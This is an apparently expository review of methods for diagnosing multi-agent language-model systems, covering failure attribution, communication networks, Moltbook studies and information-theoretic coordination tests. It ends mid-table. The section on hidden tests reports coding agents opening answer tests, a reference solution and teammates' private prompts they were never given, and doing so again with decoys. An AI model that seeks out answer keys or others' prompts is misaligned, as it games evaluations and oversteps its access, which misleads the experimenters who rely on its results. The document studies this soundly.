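A real replay restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, including the files, messages and tool results that each agent could see. The experimenter replaces one action and lets the agents continue. Because the agents' output varies, a single successful replay could be luck, so the experimenter should replay the run many times from that point, both with and without the correction. Suppose the film-counting group gives the right answer in 15 of 20 replays with a corrected comparison, and in 6 of 20 without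 one. The correction raised the success rate from 30 to 75 per cent.

The replacement should use only information the agent had at the time, because almost any step will look decisive if the replacement simply states the right answer. Whether a step counts as decisive also depends on how later actions are treated. In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even a minor early mistake decisive, because every later mistake is corrected too. Liao and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues, instead ask what would happen if the run continued from the corrected step.

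Several recent methods use additional runs. Deng and colleagues list AgenTracer, which uses replays and inserted faults to create training data; FAMAS, which compares repeated runs of the same task; and REFLECT and CausalFlow, which change individual steps. These methods give more direct evidence about causes than reading a log does, but they require more computation, and a replay can mislead if something outside the run, such as a web page, has changed.

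### Failures with no single culprit

Some failures have no decisive error even with perfect replays. For example, ruling out West City in the evacuation task requires both agent 1's fact and agent 2's. Suppose the group has already ruled out East Town, neither agent mentions its fact, and the group chooses West City.

| Correction | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports the river level | West City |
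| Agent 2 reports the dam release | West City |
| Both agents report their facts | North Hill |

Neither correction alone changes the outcome, so no step meets the definition. An annotator would still have to attribute the failure to an agent if the benchmark required one answer.

The opposite problem arises when any one of several corrections would have been enough. If two agents overlook the same arithmetic mistake and either could have stopped it, the earliest-error rule selects the agent that acted first, even though that agent may be no more responsible than the other. Who&When Pro partly addresses this by accepting more than one answer for some runs. Runs can also contain several separate faults. Aegis-Bench, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses for testing, has 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run.

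Sometimes the choice of which agent to blame depends on one's view of what each agent should have done. If one agent gives a vague instruction and another carries it out wrongly, either a clearer instruction or a clarifying question could have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues have rules for such cases, such as distinguishing the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that executed it. These rules make labels more consistent, but they are conventions about responsibility, and replaying the run cannot test them. For these failures, it is more useful to report which corrections the experimenter tried, separately and together, and how often the group succeeded after each.

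## Building and reading communication networks

When no single agent caused a failure, the cause is often what two agents did or didn't tell each other. A communication network helps to find these problems because it shows which agents were in contact with each other. An analyst can build one from an ordinary event log by making each agent a node and drawing a link from the sender of each message to its recipient, labeled with the time. The links have a direction, so a message and its reply are separate links.

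Suppose four agents exchange ten private messages.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 4 | 1 |

A link's weight is the number of messages sent along it. An analyst can count all ten messages or only the five directed pairs of agents they connect. Agents 1 and 2 exchanged seven of the messages but account for only two of the five pairs. Counting messages is better for measuring cost, and counting pairs is better for working out who could reach whom. The usual network measures count pairs.

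| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | How many agents an agent writes to | 1, 2, 2 and 0 for agents 1 to 4 |
| In-degree | How many agents write to it | 2, 1, 1 and 1 |
| Density | Links divided by the *n*(*n* − 1) possible directed pairs | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Reciprocity | Share of links with a link in the opposite direction | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Clustering | How often two partners of the same agent are also partners of each other | 3/5 = 0.60 |
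| Centralisation | How far the links concentrate on one agent, from 0 to 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Clustering and centralisation do not depend on the direction of contact. Agent 3 has three partners, who form three pairs, but only one pair, agents 1 and 2, is in contact. Agents 1 and 2 each have one pair of partners, and both pairs are in contact, so clustering is three out of five. For centralisation, the analyst subtracts each agent's number of partners from the highest number and adds up the differences. The difference is one each for agents 1 and 2 and two for agent 4, which makes four. The largest possible total is six, which occurs in a star, where one agent has contact with all the others and they have none with each other, so centralisation is four out of six.

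Building a network requires a rule for counting messages sent to everyone. In the supplier example, the pooling group sent three such messages and two private ones. If a message to everyone counts as a link to each recipient, the group used 10 of its 12 directed pairs, but if only private messages count, it used 2. Under the first rule, the copying group would have used all 12 pairs, assuming its members sent their agreement to everyone, so its network would be denser and more reciprocal than the pooling group's even though it shared fewer facts.

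### Comparing with rewired networks

A reciprocity of 0.40 means little by itself. An agent that writes to nearly everyone will write to some agents that also write to it, even if nobody is answering anybody. The right null comparison keeps each agent's activity fixed and changes its partners. A program picks two links at random, such as agent 1 to agent 2 and agent 3 to agent 4, and exchanges their recipients, so that agent 1 now writes to agent 4 and agent 3 to agent 2. It rejects any exchange that would duplicate a link or make an agent write to itself. After many exchanges the partners are random, but each agent still writes to, and hears from, as many others as before. The analyst makes many rewired networks and calculates

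*z* = (observed value − mean of the rewired values) / standard deviation of the rewired values

A value far from zero means that activity alone does not explain the result. In the four-agent example, activity alone is enough, because only three networks have those in-degrees and out-degrees, and all three have a reciprocity of 0.40 and clustering of 0.60. The original figures are therefore not evidence that these agents tended to answer one another.

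This comparison preserves the number of partners but not the number of messages. It also assumes that any agent could have written to any other, which is wrong if some finished before others started. Swapping only links from the same period reduces that problem.

### Files as part of the network

Coding agents can also coordinate through shared files, so *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) treats files as nodes too. Writing a file creates a link from the agent to the file, and reading it creates a link from the file to the reader. If one agent writes a specification and three others read it, the network has four links even if the agents send no messages. The network is incomplete, however, because the log does not record links when agents read or write files through shell commands.

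They recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small Python programs for two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the specification of one function was split into four parts (its inputs and outputs, the rules for a valid order, the discounts and the sort order), and no agent in a team had all of them or knew who had which. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing chain and had to agree with its neighbours on what they would pass to each other. A run succeeded only if the program passed every test in a hidden set.

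Destefanis and Aste varied the team size, whether one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, and whether shared files were forbidden, allowed or mandatory. They ran most configurations ten times.

### How messaging grows with team size

If every pair among *n* agents exchanged a fixed number of messages, the total would grow in proportion to *n*(*n* − 1). These figures come from one batch of runs on the distributed task.

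| Agents | Possible directed pairs | Messages per run | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 28.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 56 | 71.3 | 1.3 |

The total number of messages grew quickly with team size, but each pair exchanged fewer messages in larger teams. Destefanis and Aste report an exponent *b*, where the number of messages among *n* agents grows roughly as *n*ᵇ. On the chained task *b* was 1.92, which they call near-quadratic. The number of ordered pairs, *n*(*n* − 1), grows faster, with an exponent of about 2.4 between two and eight agents.

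They attribute most of the growth to an early round of introductions, after which fewer pairs stay in touch. This is plausible, but they identified introductions only by the time of a pair's first message, not by its content. The timing also varied between batches. In eight-agent teams on the distributed task, 90 per cent of the pairs that ever made contact had done so by about 20 per cent of the way through the messaging in one batch and about 60 per cent in another.

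A longer chain of sixteen steps allowed larger teams without leaving any agent idle. Teams sent 21.4 messages per run with four agents, 47.0 with eight and 46.8 with sixteen. Destefanis and Aste had predicted before collecting the data that the number would stop growing. Between eight and sixteen agents, messages addressed to everyone rose from 12.3 to 34.0 per run, while messages to a named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2.

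The total levels off only if a message to everyone is counted once. Counted by recipient, it rises from about 121 deliveries with eight agents (12.3 × 7 + 34.6) to about 522 with sixteen (34.0 × 15 + 12.2). The study concludes that adding agents to the largest teams requires no extra messaging. That may be true of writing messages, but the other agents still have to read them, and model developers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

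### The task and the shape of the network

To see which contacts lasted, Destefanis and Aste linked two agents only if either had messaged the other at least twice. The table gives the average number of linked partners per agent. Its last figure comes from the sixteen-step chain.

| Agents | Maximum possible | Distributed task | Chained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
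| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |
| 16 | 15 | – | 0.28 |

Agents that had to reassemble one specification talked to nearly everyone, while those working on a chain needed to agree only with their neighbours. This is good evidence that the task shapes the network, since the model and software were the same. The figure of 0.28 is less striking than it looks because it excludes messages sent to everyone, and 12 of the 20 sixteen-agent runs used only those messages.

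The study also describes the distributed teams as tightly clustered, at 0.81 with eight agents, against 0.38 for the chained task. But where links are common, an agent's partners will often also be linked to each other by chance. In the distributed teams, 78 per cent of possible pairs were in contact, against 43 per cent in the chained teams, so random links at the same density would give about the same clustering. The clustering figures therefore add little information beyond the number of partners.

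### Files in place of messages

Agents have to repeat a message for each teammate, but the whole team can read one shared file. On the distributed task, requiring shared files cut the text agents produced by about 25 per cent in teams of four and 42 per cent in teams of eight, compared with letting agents choose whether to use them. At list prices for output, this reduced the cost of an eight-agent run from about $4.30 to $2.50.

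On the chained task, the same rule increased output by 17 per cent with four agents and 10 per cent with eight. Those agents were already passing their work to each other in files, so the rule only gave them more to write. The saving depends on how much a team would otherwise repeat in messages.

Message counts alone are misleading for the runs with mandatory files, because agents had moved communication from messages to files. In a later set of runs, on a version of the distributed task in which two agents had conflicting rules, the average number of messages fell from 134 to 26 when files became mandatory, while the success rate barely changed, from 79 to 80 per cent.

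### Coordinators and busy agents

Naming one agent as coordinator did not make it the centre of the network. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels that carried significantly more of an agent's messages than they would if the agent spread its messages evenly. In eight-agent teams, they found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task. Having a coordinator also did not help in the later runs with conflicting rules, where teams with one succeeded 74 per cent of the time and teams without one 76 per cent.

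This is weaker evidence about leadership in general. Only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned the role, so the other agents had no reason to report to it unless it told them about the role. The test for a hub is also strict and could miss a mild one. For an agent with seven partners, one channel would have to carry about 39 per cent of the agent's messages to count, compared with 14 per cent under an even spread. A centralisation score would have been a more direct check.

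The agents that sent the most messages often had no part of the task specification. Destefanis and Aste gave each of the distributed task's four parts to one agent, which left four agents in a team of eight without one. Agents without a part sent 62 per cent of all messages in eight-agent teams, or 13.7 each per run compared with 8.4 for the others. Destefanis and Aste explain that these agents have to ask for everything. Someone who ranked agents by out-degree or messages sent might mistake those without a part for leaders.

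### The rounding rule nobody owned

A communication network can provide information that a score doesn't, as an eight-step task for preparing invoices shows. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten runs.

Every failure involved rounding money. The tax agent had instructions to pass on unrounded amounts, and the invoice-formatting agent had instructions to round everything once at the end. Together these instructions specified when to round, but each agent had only its own. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could reconcile them itself. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but they never agreed on a rule.

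Destefanis and Aste found this failure by reading the specification and the transcripts and seeing the same error ten times, not by analyzing the network. The network shows that different agents were responsible for the two steps. That makes the boundary between the steps a sensible place to look, and it suggests giving one agent responsibility for the rule as a remedy.

### The search for the hidden tests

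The file links also revealed behaviour that Destefanis and Aste had not expected. They had put the hidden tests and a reference solution outside the agents' working folders but had not blocked access. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. In 129 runs an agent read another agent's private prompt. The researchers had neither told the agents to look for these files nor forbidden them to.

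This affected the measurements as well as the scores. Eight-agent teams in one configuration averaged 38.8 file reads per run, but only about 15 of those were reads of the team's own work, so the total can overstate how much the agents shared.

Destefanis and Aste then ran the distributed task 244 more times with eight agents, after moving the real files and leaving decoys with the same names. Agents opened the decoy test file in 80 per cent of these runs and the decoy of another agent's prompt in 66 per cent. The log recorded no reads of the real files, although it would have missed any made through the shell. The main findings about coordinators and files held up, but the new runs did not reproduce an earlier difference under one file rule, where teams without a coordinator had succeeded in 20 runs out of 20 and teams with one in 6 out of 10.

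Destefanis and Aste interpret the searches as a tendency to look for the answer key. Reading the reference solution fits this interpretation. The decoy results are more ambiguous, because programmers normally look for a project's tests, and another agent's prompt was the quickest source of the missing parts of the specification. Whatever the reason, an agent that reads a teammate's prompt gets information from that teammate without any message passing between them.

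### Two batches with different growth rates

Destefanis and Aste ran every configuration without a coordinator in two batches, using identical prompts and the same model version. On the chained task, the growth exponent was 1.92 in one batch and 1.93 in the other, and none of the 27 matched configurations differed significantly between batches in the number of messages.

On the distributed task, 13 of the 27 differed. In one configuration, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. The growth exponent was 1.76 in one batch (95 per cent interval 1.57 to 1.96) and 2.44 in the other (2.32 to 2.57). Since the number of pairs grows with an exponent of about 2.4, the lower exponent means that each pair exchanges fewer messages as teams grow, and the higher one that each pair exchanges about as many as before.

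Destefanis and Aste conclude that a single run is one sample from a wide distribution. Their data support a stronger warning, that an interval calculated from one batch of runs is too narrow however many runs the batch contains. Two batches of ten would rarely differ as much as theirs did if all the runs were independent samples from the same distribution, so the runs in a batch must have shared something that the experimenters did not control. The cause is unknown. A gradual change in the model is an unlikely explanation, because the batches overlapped in time and the chained runs agreed despite being further apart in time.

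An experimenter can account for differences between batches by spreading the runs of each configuration over several batches and treating both the batch and the run as units when calculating uncertainty. Two batches are enough to reveal these differences but not to estimate their size. Tasks that let agents organise themselves probably need more batches than tasks that specify who must talk to whom.

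### Reciprocity on Moltbook

The coding teams were small, and the experimenters knew every member. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents launched in January 2026, has an open population. People set up the agents, which post and comment through the site's programming interface. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, collected 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts up to 31 July.

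Early measurements of how often Moltbook's agents answer one another differ about twentyfold. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) the highest. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a rate in between.

| Study | Period | What creates a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Comments on posts | 1.0% |
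| *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* | Up to 4 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% |
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |

Suppose agent A writes a post, agent B comments on it, and A replies to B's comment. A and B have a reciprocal link if the network includes replies. If it includes only comments on posts, A would also have to comment on one of B's posts for the link to be reciprocal. The network in *Let There Be Claws* includes only comments on posts, so it leaves out replies like A's, the most ordinary form of conversation. It also includes at most 100 comments per post, because the site's interface supplied no more.

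Missing comments lower measured reciprocity even if they are missing at random, because a link counts as reciprocal only if the data include comments in both directions. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes a dataset with 78.8 per cent of the site's comments. If each link rested on one comment, a true reciprocity of 20 per cent would appear as about 16 per cent.

The share of a network's connections that run in both directions depends on whether the analyst counts links or pairs of accounts. Holtz's network has 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs of accounts, so 6,899 pairs have links in both directions. These pairs account for 19.7 per cent of the links but only 10.9 per cent of the connected pairs.

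Moltbook's agents may still converse less than people do. Holtz found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with an equally long period on Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit let users create their own communities, and found more reciprocal exchanges on Reddit. This is a better comparison than Moltbook comments with, say, Facebook friendships, although the two forums may show their users different content.

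### Clustering and fragility

Clustering varies even more, partly because it has two common definitions. The one in the four-agent example pools all pairs of partners. The other averages the agents' individual scores, so an agent with two partners counts as much as one with 2,000. Holtz's network scores 0.043 on the first and 0.470 on the second. The pooled figure is lower because most of an active account's thousands of partners have no contact with each other. The average is higher because a quiet account can easily score 1 if its only two partners are both very active.

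Network measures also depend on the rule for drawing links. *MoltGraph* (2026) built three versions of its network from the same month of data, and average clustering ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. Price and colleagues built a second network, in which two accounts are linked if they ever posted in the same community. Any three accounts that have posted in the site's general community therefore form a triangle, whether or not they have read each other's posts. About 62 per cent of all possible pairs are linked in this network, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the network of comments.

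*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* reports that clustering was 670 times that of an equivalent random network. A random network in which all accounts are about equally active is a weak baseline, because a few very active accounts produce many triangles by themselves. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used a stricter baseline, rewiring partners while preserving each account's in-degree and out-degree. Clustering was still higher than in the rewired networks, so activity alone does not explain it.

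They also found that almost every type of connected three-account group, including triangles, was less common than in the rewired networks, which seems to contradict the first result. This may be because they counted these groups in a random sample of 5,000 of the 17,417 accounts. If the sample missed some of the most active accounts, all the counts would be low.

In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested how well the network holds together by removing accounts and measuring how much of the largest connected group remained.

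| Accounts removed | At random | Those with comments from the most accounts | Those that commented on the most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20 per cent of accounts leaves at most 80 per cent, so the random column shows almost no fragmentation. Removing the accounts that commented most widely broke the network apart. Sodano and colleagues conclude that societies of agents may become centralised and fragile without anybody planning it.

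Unequal commenting is a simpler explanation for the result. One account wrote more than 120,000 of the 1.5 million comments, while at least a quarter of accounts wrote none. An account that never comments is connected to the network only through those who comment on it, so removing the most prolific commenters cuts it off, though others could still read its posts. If some of the prolific accounts were posting spam, the forum might work better without them. Sodano and colleagues did not compare Moltbook with rewired networks, so their figures do not show that it is more fragile than other networks with similarly unequal activity.

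### Operators, puppet accounts and platform design

A link on Moltbook may reflect a decision by a person. Owners write their agents' instructions, and *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outside observers cannot see them. An owner who tells an agent to welcome every newcomer will produce a hub with thousands of one-way links. Some accounts may not be agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that the site does not restrict human participation, and Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw which implied that the site had little or no way to check who operated an account.

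One person can also run many accounts. Price and colleagues found 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, posted in the same few communities and were each linked to nearly all the others. They could be run by one operator, be the agents of several enthusiasts, or be agents that took up the subject from one another, and the network would look the same in all three cases. The text of the messages gives some further evidence of automation. In Holtz's data, 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent of all messages.

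Moltbook's design affects which agents meet. About two-thirds of early posts were in the general community, where every agent could find the same popular posts. Price and colleagues found that 46.3 per cent of accounts made only one post or comment, so these accounts could not form a relationship by receiving a comment on a post and returning it. Rewiring accounts for this inactivity, but it cannot separate the effects of owners' instructions and the site's design from the agents' own choices. Hou and Ji therefore describe Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI.

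### Cascades in large teams

A network can also link pieces of work instead of agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave tasks to teams of 8 to 512 agents and linked each claim an agent made to the earlier claims it built on. A cascade is everything that descends from one original claim. Agents could extend a cascade by delegating a subtask, revising a claim or contradicting one, and could consolidate it by merging several claims.

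Most cascades were small, but a few were enormous, with the largest containing 1,320 events. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Venkatesh and Cui describe it with the formula

probability of size *x* ∝ *x*^(−α) × e^(−*x*/*c*)

where a smaller α means that large cascades are more common, and *c* sets the size beyond which they become rare. They report that α always lies between 2 and 3. Their own breakdown by task and team structure includes values from 1.82 to 3.07, so the claim of a consistent range is too strong, although the distributions are clearly uneven.

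They argue that attention attracts attention, because claims that already had responses were more likely to get more. The same pattern would arise if some claims were more important from the start. The largest cascades also grew with team size, partly because larger teams received larger sets of tasks.

The "intellectual elites" of the title are the agents that do a disproportionate share of the work. In the largest teams, the busiest tenth of active agents did about 34 per cent of it. The right baseline for this figure is random assignment, not an equal share of 10 per cent, because chance alone makes some agents busier than others. If agents averaged one contribution each, assigned at random, the busiest tenth of those that contributed would make about 21 per cent of the contributions. With more contributions per agent, the chance figure would be closer to 10 per cent.

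The most useful finding is that merges were relatively rare in the largest teams. For every 100 events that extended a cascade, there were 21 merges in small teams with short cascades, but only 7 in the largest cascades of 512-agent teams. Venkatesh and Cui infer that large teams open up more lines of work than they bring together. The ratio alone does not establish this, because one merge can combine many claims (up to 33 in their data). They therefore added a rule that made agents merge claims whenever a cascade became too unbalanced. Success rates rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to their previous level, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely connected teams, where the imbalance had been greatest. This is better evidence that too little merging contributed to the failures, because the experimenters changed the merging directly.

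### Possible and actual influence

The times on the links limit who could have influenced whom, because an agent can pass on information only after receiving it. In the supplier example, agent 4 never wrote to agent 2, but it wrote to agent 3 before agent 3 wrote to everyone, so the April deadline could have reached agent 2. If agent 3 had written to everyone before hearing from agent 4, the deadline could not have reached agent 2 through the network.

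The date never reached agent 2 because agent 3 passed on only its conclusion, but an analyst has to read the messages to learn this. Even a message that contains the right fact may have no effect, and only a rerun can test whether it had one.

To rule out influence, researchers also need a record of every channel between agents. A network built only from messages would have missed the agents that read their teammates' prompts, and it cannot explain why agents' actions match when they have had no contact.

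## Testing for coordination when agents exchange no messages

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages if they all learn the result of their combined actions. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a game that isolates this kind of coordination. Each player privately submits a whole number from 0 to 50, and a computer compares the sum with a hidden target. All the players get the same feedback and adjust their numbers until the sum matches the target.

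Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents play this game. The only feedback the agents received was "too high" or "too low". They never saw the sum or one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group, so they could influence each other only through this feedback.

### Why identical strategies oscillate

Suppose two agents have to reach 61. Both use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback leaves open and rounding up.

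| Round | Guesses | Sum | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | Too low |
| 2 | 38 and 38 | 76 | Too high |
| 3 | 32 and 32 | 64 | Too high |
| 4 | 29 and 29 | 58 | Too low |
| 5 | 31 and 31 | 62 | Too high |
| 6 | 30 and 30 | 60 | Too low |

If both agents keep following the feedback, their sum will alternate between 62 and 60 forever, because two identical guesses always have an even sum. If one agent stays at 30 while the other moves to 31, they reach the target of 61 immediately. Ten agents making identical guesses can reach only multiples of ten. When Riedl simulated groups of identical binary searchers, they solved the game only when the target was divisible by the group size.

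The agents have to behave differently from one another to solve the game, but they can do this without thinking about one another. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players that each picked a step size at random, kept it while the feedback stayed the same, and reduced it when the feedback changed direction. Groups of these players solved the game in 10.29 rounds on average, compared with 10.51 for human groups. Solving the game is therefore evidence of coordination but not of social reasoning.

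### Entropy and mutual information

A success rate doesn't show how the agents' guesses fitted together. Riedl studies this with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a quantity *X* is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has 0.81 bits, and one that always lands heads has 0.

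Mutual information is how much the entropy of one quantity falls, on average, when we learn another:

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose a group's sum is too high in half of all rounds and too low in the other half, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. After agent 1 makes a high guess, the next sum is too low three times out of four, and after a low guess it is too high three times out of four. Knowing agent 1's guess reduces the uncertainty about the next outcome to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information between the two is 0.19 bits. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it can detect relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss, but it doesn't show what caused them.

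### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

With two agents, the same amount of information can come about in different ways. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources *A* and *B* carry about a target *T* into four parts. Each source may have unique information that the other lacks. Redundancy is information that each source carries by itself, and synergy is information that only the two together carry. The parts add up as follows:

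I(*A*; *T*) = unique to *A* + redundancy

I(*B*; *T*) = unique to *B* + redundancy

I(*A*, *B*; *T*) = unique to *A* + unique to *B* + redundancy + synergy

The XOR of two independent coin flips, *A* and *B*, is a variable *T* that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only *A* or only *B* leaves *T* as uncertain as before, but seeing both determines it. Each flip alone carries 0 bits of information about *T* and the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

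Now suppose both agents copy a signal that stays the same from one round to the next, and *T* is the signal's next value. Either agent alone gives the full 1 bit of information about *T*, and the other adds nothing.

A simple way to look for synergy is to take the information the sources carry together and subtract the information each carries alone. By the equations above, this whole-minus-parts score equals synergy minus redundancy.

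| Case | *A* alone | *B* alone | Both | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = *A* XOR *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both copy a persistent signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| *T* contains one bit of each kind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The last case has a full bit of synergy, but an equal amount of redundancy cancels it in the score. A score of zero or below is therefore not evidence that synergy is absent.

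The decomposition has 4 parts with two sources, 18 with three and 166 with four, according to *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), which applies the same method to written text. This growth makes a full decomposition infeasible for ten agents, so Riedl uses smaller tests.

### Three tests for a group

Riedl converts each guess into a deviation from an equal share of the target. If ten agents must reach 80, an equal share is 8, and a guess of 11 is a deviation of +3. The group error *V* is the sum of the deviations. Riedl then sorts each quantity into two categories, high and low, and the tests measure how well one round predicts the next. Below, a prime (′) marks the next round.

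The pairwise test takes two agents' current guesses as the sources and both of their next guesses as the target:

I(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*; *Xᵢ*′, *Xⱼ*′) = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundancy + synergy

The group's score is the median synergy over all 45 pairs of agents.

The whole-group test is a whole-minus-parts score, in which the group error takes the place of the whole:

*S* = I(*V*; *V*′) − Σ I(*Xₖ*; *V*′)

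A positive score means the current group error provides more information about the next one than the total from each agent's contribution taken separately. Redundancy can lower this score a lot. If all ten agents carried the same 1 bit, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

The triplet test measures how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the next group error, and how much they add to the best pair among them:

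*I*₃ = I(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*, *Xₖ*; *V*′)

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − the largest information from any two of the three

Both are medians over 120 triplets. A positive *G*₃ means that the third agent adds something, which could be synergy or just unique information.

### Short runs, shuffles and stable roles

Estimates of mutual information from short runs are too high, because a few rounds nearly always contain some accidental pattern. For two unrelated quantities with *a* and *b* possible values and *N* observations, the average estimate is roughly

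(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2)

With ten observations of two high-or-low quantities, this bias is about 0.07 bits. In the pairwise test, the sources and the target each have four possible combinations of values, and the formula gives 0.65 bits, although it is only a rough guide with so little data. Riedl limits the bias by using only two categories and by adding half an observation to every combination so that none has an estimated probability of zero.

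The main safeguard is a null comparison, which serves the same purpose as rewiring a communication network. Riedl shuffles the guesses in two ways and recalculates the scores. The first shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within each round. The group error stays the same, but the guesses labelled "agent 3" now come from many different agents, so any effect of consistent identities disappears. After the second shuffle, guesses no longer line up in time with what came before and after. A group's p-value is the share of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the original. Shuffled copies are as short as the original run, so subtracting their median score also removes much of the bias.

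The paper describes the time shuffle in two ways, and the two procedures test different things. In the main text, the shuffle preserves each agent's own sequence and disrupts the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which disrupts each agent's sequence but keeps the agents aligned within each round.

To look for stable roles, Riedl uses a mixed model, a regression that separates differences between agents from changes over time:

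deviation = average + shift in that round + agent's usual level + agent's trend + noise

If agent 3 usually guesses two above its share and agent 7 two below, a model that includes each agent's usual level will fit the guesses better. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than expected by chance. But agents that start from different guesses and then follow the same feedback can also keep guessing differently, so a stable difference doesn't necessarily mean that an agent adopted a role in response to the others.

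### Results from 600 groups

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The second added personas, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction that the paper summarises as "think about what other agents might do".

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
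|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group score above shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information *I*₃ above shuffled data | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Triplet gain *G*₃ | Slightly positive | Near zero | Near zero |

Personas also led to more groups with stable differences between agents, and the third prompt led to even more. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

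Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" of agents into "higher-order collectives", and that only the third prompt produced complementary behaviour directed at the goal. In the table, however, evidence of synergy was weakest under that prompt. *I*₃ rose, but it counts redundant information as well as synergy, and the near-zero *G*₃ means that a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the agents converging on a shared response to the feedback, which made their information redundant.

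The summary of the third prompt also leaves out its instruction to consider whether others are guessing high or low and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Agents in this condition may have made complementary guesses because they were told to, so those guesses are poor evidence that the agents developed this behaviour by themselves. It is a separate question whether agents' behaviour can show theory of mind when their prompt mentions other minds.

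### A significant total from insignificant groups

On the whole-group test, about 21 of the 600 groups (3.5 per cent) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. Yet the combined test was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

These results can both be right. Riedl combines the groups with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln *p* over all of them. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the combined result would be highly significant. A small effect in many groups could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that makes real runs score slightly higher than shuffled ones, as the shared feedback may do.

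Three agents might each flip a coin to decide whether to guess high or low. The sum is too high if at least two guess high. All three then hear the feedback and go the other way, so the next sum errs in the opposite direction. The first error predicts the direction of the second perfectly, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. Each agent's coin flip agrees with the majority three times out of four, so it carries only 0.19 bits about the second error. The whole-group score is 1 − 3 × 0.19, or about 0.43. The agents have not adjusted to one another or got closer to the target, but a time shuffle would remove the pattern and make the real score look significant.

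Riedl partly addresses this by comparing the agents with simulated binary searchers that only react to feedback. The whole-group score stayed positive after this correction, with a median of 0.11 bits. The pairwise test was less stable, and its p-values depended heavily on the correction when guesses were sorted into three categories instead of two.

| Correction | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
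|---|---|---|---|
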